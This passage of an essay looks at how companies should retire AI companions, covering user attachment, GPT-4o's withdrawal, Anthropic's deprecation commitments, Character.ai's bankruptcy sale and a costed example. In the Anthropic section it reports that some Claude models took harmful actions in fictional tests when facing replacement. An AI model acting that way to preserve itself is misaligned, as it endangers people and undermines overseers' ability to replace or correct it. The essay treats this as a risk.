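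The fiction suits infants better than AI. Almost every infant it covers will become a person within a few years if others look after her. The companion will not, so protecting it could only benefit some other system later. The fiction would also cover millions of characters on a single service, many of which someone may have written in a few minutes and never opened again. If deleting each of them required a solemn review, employees would soon approve the reviews without reading them, and that habit would not protect a system that really had something at stake.

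Warren refused to extend the rule's protection to fetuses because doing so would have harmed women. A rule that made AI systems hard to stop would likewise harm the people whom a dangerous system threatened.

A less demanding way to set a good precedent is to record the reason for each ending. Suppose one company deletes a companion and explains that it owns the software and may do as it likes. Another deletes an identical companion after checking for signs that it has interests, finding none, and recording how it checked. Only the first company's explanation would apply just as well to a later system that did have interests. The second company could check each model once instead of checking every character. Storing a retired model's weights also makes it possible to correct a mistake.

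### Trust that companies will stop unsafe systems

People need to trust that someone will stop a dangerous machine even if its owners or users love it. Airplane passengers rely on the authorities to ground the whole fleet if they find a serious fault. If a company kept an unsafe companion running because its users would grieve, everyone else would have reason to worry about the company's other systems. In that case the social-practice reason favors ending the companion.

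Users' attachment to an AI system could make it harder to retire or change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that once enough people are attached to a system, providers and regulators have less time left to change it.

Naito collected 150 public posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. More than 90% came from X. Naito and a language model separately sorted the posts into six categories, and Naito made the final choice where the two differed.

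| Type of post | Japanese (74 posts) | English (76 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment or dependency | 78% | 38% |
| Criticism of the platform or company | 1% | 8% |
| Effects on habits or daily life | 4% | 7% |
| Insults | 1% | 9% |
| Comparisons of performance | 1% | 7% |
| Other, including many jokes and memes | 14% | 32% |

The gap in attachment is large, but the method probably exaggerates it somewhat. Naito put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category, and such posts were more common in Japanese. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Naito and the model classified 27 posts differently, and even if all 27 had been Japanese posts wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese figure would still have been 42%.

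The coding was also less reliable than reported. Naito gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, of 0.82. But the coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, which is 82% agreement before correcting for chance, so the real kappa was probably nearer 0.7.

Naito attributes the gap to culture, suggesting that Japanese users think of themselves more in terms of their relationships, while English-speaking users are more individualistic. The study didn't test this. People who post about GPT-4o in the two languages may also differ in age, in how they use ChatGPT, or in what they consider normal to write on X. Like other counts of posts, these percentages don't show how many users were attached.

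The study's subtitle refers to "regulatory acceptance", but Naito didn't ask anyone about regulation, and none of the six categories covers opinions on it. The claim that attachment makes people less willing to accept regulation is an inference from how upset users were. A user might be heartbroken about losing GPT-4o and still want regulators to be able to withdraw dangerous models.

To find out, researchers could describe the shutdown of a popular companion to a representative sample in each country. They could randomly tell some people that the company was saving money and others that the companion had endangered users, then ask whether the company should be allowed to shut it down. If attached users objected about equally to both shutdowns, Naito's worry would be much better supported.

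The #Keep4o protests support a weaker version of the worry, since they delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but didn't prevent it. Six months could matter a great deal if a model were dangerous. Naito recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement schedules and short periods when both the old and new models are available. These measures would help when a company is replacing a safe model, but keeping the old model available would be a mistake if it was endangering people.

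Companies therefore need to be honest about why they are closing a service. If a company says a companion is unsafe when the real reason is that it costs too much, users who find out will have less reason to believe the next safety warning, even if that warning is true. If a company reverses a commercial decision because users protest, it hasn't shown that it would also give way on safety. But people can't know which kind of decision it reversed unless the company has said whether its reason was commercial or about safety.

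A company can make a promise to users without conflicting with this kind of trust, as long as it states the exception when it makes the promise. For example, it can guarantee a character for a year unless the character proves dangerous. If it does, the company has to stop people from using the character but need not destroy it. Engineers may need the character's weights and memories to find out what went wrong, and the company can keep these in secure storage unless someone might steal or misuse them.

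## Choosing whether and how to end a system: a worked case

Suppose the company in the companion case has decided it can't run the service at a loss forever. It could delete everything tonight, give three months' notice, or hand the character to another company. The woman who confides in the character nearly every evening would fare very differently under each option.

### What each way of ending does for people

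| Way of ending | What the user has afterward | Indirect reasons it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | Nothing | Some users' wish that nobody else read their chats; public trust that companies stop dangerous systems |
| Notice, with export of chats | Her past conversations, and material for rebuilding the character elsewhere | The company's duty to someone it invited to rely on it; trust in its promises |
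| Farewell period | A last conversation that she knew was the last | The same duty; the character reason against treating users callously |
| Legacy access | The same character for a while | Her wish to go on talking to it, until access ends |
| Stored weights | Nothing she can use | Researchers' interest in old models; a good precedent for later systems |
| Transfer to another operator | Possibly the same character for years | Her wish to go on talking to it, if the new owner changes little |

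A company can combine most of these options, but immediate deletion rules out all the others. It is also rarely necessary, since a company can switch off a dangerous system without destroying it, and can delete the chats of users who request it without deleting everyone else's.

Storing the weights preserves only the model, and it does little for a user who can't reach the character. If the company keeps the weights but wipes the character's description and memories, a revived model might sound familiar to her but would otherwise be a stranger. Storing all three would cost little more, but it would mean keeping two years of what she told the character in confidence, so the company should ask her first.

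A farewell period needs a closing date, but the company also has to reach people who haven't logged in for a while, and it should make sure the character can talk about the ending.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, but only for paying subscribers. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It also gave users 15 days' notice of the model's final date, February 13.

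This legacy access gave attached subscribers what they most wanted, but the final notice was short for someone who had talked to the same companion for a year or two and might have wanted to try rebuilding it elsewhere.

OpenAI justified the retirement by pointing to low use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how much people would lose. Out of every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. If the total included free users, it counted people who couldn't have chosen the model. A daily figure also misses most of the people who talked to it once or twice a week.

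Some customers kept access to GPT-4o for longer. Businesses and schools could use it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still reach the model through the API, the interface that connects other software to it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes continued access to older models as a limited transition period for organizations whose work relies on them.

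So an office with an automated task got seven more weeks than a subscriber who had confided in the model. OpenAI may have had a good reason. Bereaved families were suing it over GPT-4o's warmth, and it may have thought the most attached users were also the most at risk. If so, low use wasn't the whole explanation, and users deserved to hear the rest. If the company had no such worry, it could have told subscribers how to reach the model through the API. Among attached users, only those who could write a little software were able to keep talking to GPT-4o after February 13.

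### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* listed a safety risk among the downsides of retiring a model, along with drawbacks for users and researchers and possible harm to the model itself. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

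The safety risk is an indirect reason, because a model that acts dangerously to avoid replacement can hurt people whether or not it has interests of its own. This risk is a reason to retire models carefully and train them to accept replacement, but it would be a bad reason to keep one running, since the models that resisted most would then run longest.

Anthropic also explained that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public rise roughly in line with the number of models. An old model is expensive for each person who still uses it, because the company has to keep computers ready for it however few people log in. Storing weights costs little, so the company promised that first.

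The company also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic published a support page. If the model has no interests, its request doesn't matter for the model's sake, but granting it may help users just as much.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. After retiring it, Anthropic kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers who asked, so paying users lost almost nothing. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved its character. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays. If the model has no interests, the newsletter matters only to the people who enjoy reading it.

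Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models. It usually gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*, after which requests to the model fail. Opus 3 had about six months' notice, while Claude Opus 4.5 will have exactly 60 days, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027.

These notices go to developers, but people attached to a model may not be developers. If a small company builds a companion app on Claude, Anthropic emails the company. A woman who uses the app learns that her companion's model is ending only if the app maker tells her. The notice period therefore has to be long enough for the app maker to find a replacement and then for its users to try it.

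### The sale of Character.ai

Character.ai's owner couldn't choose to go on as before. In its bankruptcy filing of October 12, the company estimated that its assets and debts were each between $50 million and $100 million, according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, or about $7 million a month, while monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). Legal costs contributed to the failure, but the company told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). It had already tried to reduce the cost of running the product.

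Users could keep talking to their characters during the sale, and *An Update on Character.ai* reminded them that they could export or delete their data. In effect, they had several weeks' notice of a possible ending.

The sale also raised the privacy problem that comes with any transfer. On November 14 the company picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old firm, as an opening bidder at $10 million in cash. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the proposed agreement didn't limit how the buyer could use or resell them. California's attorney general said the company had promised users not to sell their data.

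In response, the judge made the company name the bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a much higher bid. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* puts the total, including other consideration, at more than $32 million. The company now says that no minor's account or data will go to the buyer, and that the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. Immersive Holdings is the backup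 bidder if the deal fails.

For an attached adult this is probably better than a shutdown. But the original agreement depended on a court order to move chats without asking users again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company could have asked each adult at login whether to move the account, export it or delete it. A buyer would probably pay less for a platform whose users might refuse, and the creditors would bear that loss. The creditors have a real claim, but they lent money to a business, while the users were confiding in what they thought was private.

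### Why a loss that seems reversible is hard to get over

The study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues helps explain why some endings are harder on users than others. The researchers collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to find those that might be about the end of a relationship with an AI. They then read about 800 of these in six rounds, stopping when further posts added no new themes.

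Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's technology. After moving a companion from ChatGPT to Kindroid, one wrote that "he's running in Kindroid". When something changed, users who thought this way had to judge how much like a person the companion was, whether the loss was final, and who had caused it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe seven patterns that result. In two, users lose a companion they consider a person, either because the company has trapped it behind restrictions or because the companion has permanently changed. Two more resemble breakups, one that the company forces on the couple and one that the companion seems to choose. In another, users who treat the companion as a tool complain of a glitch. In the last two, users choose to leave, with strong attachment in one and little in the other.

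People who thought the company had trapped their companion often couldn't stop trying to rescue it. They believed it still existed behind a restriction, so giving up felt like abandoning it, and there was always another prompt or service to try. When an attempt partly worked, they grew hopeful again, then went through the loss again when the next one failed. One user kept loading archives of old conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction.

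Poonsiriwong and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call ambiguous loss, in which nobody can confirm that the person is gone, as when a soldier is missing. They also draw on a theory that people grieve best by alternating between facing the loss and getting on with life. Someone still trying to repair the companion never gets to the second part.

Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. One made rules against sending "one last message" and kept to them. But people who choose to leave may already be ready to, so the study can't show that letting users trigger the ending would help those who don't want it. Rescue attempts are also overrepresented in the posts, because people trying to fix a companion have a reason to ask a forum for help, while those who have accepted the loss may not.

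The researchers propose four design principles:

- **Closure:** make it plain that the relationship has ended, and let the user choose when to end it where possible.
- **Restoration:** leave room to mourn, then help the user turn to other things.
- **Practice:** present role-play as rehearsal for dealing with people, and make the companion less humanlike.
- **Relatedness:** direct the user toward other people.

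One example is a companion drawn as a cloud, which forms and disperses. When the user manages to contact a friend despite her anxiety, the app congratulates her and suggests that she and the companion might finish. Later screens offer a shared farewell and a record of what she has learned.

These are sketches, and the study didn't include a user trial. The advice on closure fits the evidence best. The idea of an app that decides when its user has outgrown it is more doubtful. A shy student might welcome it, but a woman of seventy who has friends and likes her evening conversations with the app might find it insulting.

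Keeping a model's weights may make it harder for users to find closure. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point, and a user who reads that may go on waiting. Yet in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people mourned less when they could go back to the old version. These points are compatible, because being able to go back now is different from hoping to do so at some unknown date. A company that stores a character should tell users either when they can expect it back or that it has no plan to revive it.

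### A case with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A free companion service has 50,000 users and costs $60,000 a month to run. A survey of a random sample indicates that 5% of users, or 2,500 people, are strongly attached to their companions. The running cost is $24 a month for each strongly attached user, or $288 a year. If only 1% (500 people) were strongly attached, it would be $120 a month each.

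The service costs $1.20 a month per user overall. That is about twice what Character.ai spent on computing for each of its roughly 12 million monthly users, so the example isn't extravagant.

The $24 is the cost of postponing one strongly attached user's loss by a month. It is somewhat overstated, because the other 47,500 users also get something from the service. It doesn't measure what the companion is worth to that user, and there is no formula for converting grief into dollars, but the company can compare it with other ways of spending money on the same people.

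Suppose the company gives 90 days' notice, which costs $180,000 in running costs. It also spends $50,000 on export tools and on helping users try other services, and $150,000 on counseling, or $600 for each of the 250 people who take it hardest. This careful ending costs $380,000, or $152 for each strongly attached user. The company will owe its users a similar ending whenever it closes the service. Running the service for another year first would cost a further $720,000, and users would then face the same loss and might be more attached.

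The company should therefore close the service, but carefully. The money helps users more if it is spent on closing the service well than on keeping it running. A delay would make more sense if someone else would pay for it, or if a buyer seemed likely to appear within a few months.

If 500 users were strongly attached instead of 2,500, the argument for running the service beyond the notice period would be five times weaker, but the argument for giving notice would hardly change. The same 90 days would cost $360 for each attached user, but each would have confided in a companion just as the 2,500 did, and being part of a smaller group doesn't reduce what each is owed. If the company promised 90 days' notice, it would still have to give it.

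### Which changes alter the decision

| What the company learns | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Close after 90 days' notice, with exports, last conversations and help |
| Only 1% are strongly attached | The same |
| The character has a serious safety fault | Stop it now |
| A successor suits most attached users | Close, after a trial of the successor |
| Enough users will pay | Keep a smaller service running |

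Engineers discover that the character sometimes encourages suicidal thoughts. They estimate that each month it contributes to one serious injury for every 20,000 users. With 50,000 users, that is 2.5 injuries a month, or seven to eight during a 90-day notice period. Giving users time to say goodbye doesn't justify those injuries, so the company has to stop the conversations immediately.

The company still owes users most of the rest. It should tell them the real reason, give them a person to talk to, and let them export their chats. This help has to be ready when the character stops answering. The company must not transfer the character to another company until someone fixes the fault, because that would only move the danger. If engineers can repair the fault in a week without changing the character much, the company can suspend the service for that week and then return to the original plan.

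**A good successor.** The company lets the 2,500 strongly attached users try their companions on a newer, cheaper model, and 2,000 of them decide that the result is still the companion they know. The other 500 would lose something important, and keeping the old service for them would again cost $120 a month each. The case for closing is now stronger, but it depends on the users' own judgment. If the company had just announced that the new model was better, it would not know whether 500 people were unhappy or 2,000.

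**Users who will pay.** Legacy access could cost less than the full service. Suppose $24,000 of the monthly cost is fixed and the other $36,000 depends on how much users talk to the system. If the strongly attached users do 30% of the talking, a service for them alone costs $34,800 a month, or about $14 each. If 2,000 of them will pay $20 a month, that brings in $40,000, which isn't enough for the full service but covers the smaller one, including access for the 500 who can't or won't pay.

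This does reverse the decision. The company can run the smaller service itself or let another operator take it over, and it has little reason to refuse. But it should collect deposits before relying on the money, because people promise more in surveys than they later pay. It should also show how it set the price, because a company that knows how attached its users are could threaten an unnecessary closure and then charge them to cancel it.

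If the character has the safety fault and contented users are willing to pay to keep it running, the decision should depend on the fault. Their money can pay for servers, but it doesn't make the character any less dangerous to a suicidal user.

### Mistakes that distort the decision

All these sums depend on the number of attached users, which a company can easily overestimate by counting posts as people. If 500 users each write five posts and the company counts the posts as 2,500 attached people, it will calculate a cost of $24 a month per person when the true figure is $120.

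Even the number of posts can be unreliable. Poonsiriwong and colleagues introduce their study as covering more than 80,000 posts about endings, roughly the number their software picked out. When the two lead researchers read 500 random posts, only 50 were about endings. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 31,000 posts about endings.

The company could also easily count one loss more than once. It might count the user's grief as her loss, again as a breach of its duty to her, and again as harm to public trust. To check, the company can imagine that she wouldn't grieve and ask which objections remain. A broken promise of 90 days would remain, so it counts separately from her sadness. Similarly, if the company puts a dollar value on users' grief and then adds the $20 a month they would pay to avoid it, it has counted much of the grief twice.

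The error can also favor the company. Suppose it surveys users after 2,000 of them have happily moved to the successor, finds that only 1% are still strongly attached to the old service, and then subtracts more because a good successor exists. This counts the successor twice, because the survey result already reflects its effect.

Silence is also poor evidence. Character.ai posted its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on its blog on November 5. Anyone who objected to the sale had to file a written objection with a court in Delaware and send it to several sets of lawyers by 4 p.m. on November 18. The company picked Smirks and Pangs only four days before that deadline. Such rules may suit creditors, who have their own lawyers, but we can't infer from the silence of a teenager or a lonely widower what he wanted done with his chats.

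In the invented case, the company might email all 50,000 users and hear from 3,000. Of these, 2,000 ask it to transfer their companions and 1,000 ask it to delete everything. The other 47,000 haven't agreed to either. Some never saw the message, and others may be too embarrassed to admit they care. The company has to do something with their data, and it should start with a step it can undo. It could lock the data away for a year, send reminders, and then delete whatever nobody has claimed. Handing the data to a buyer on the first day can't be undone, because the buyer may already have read it.
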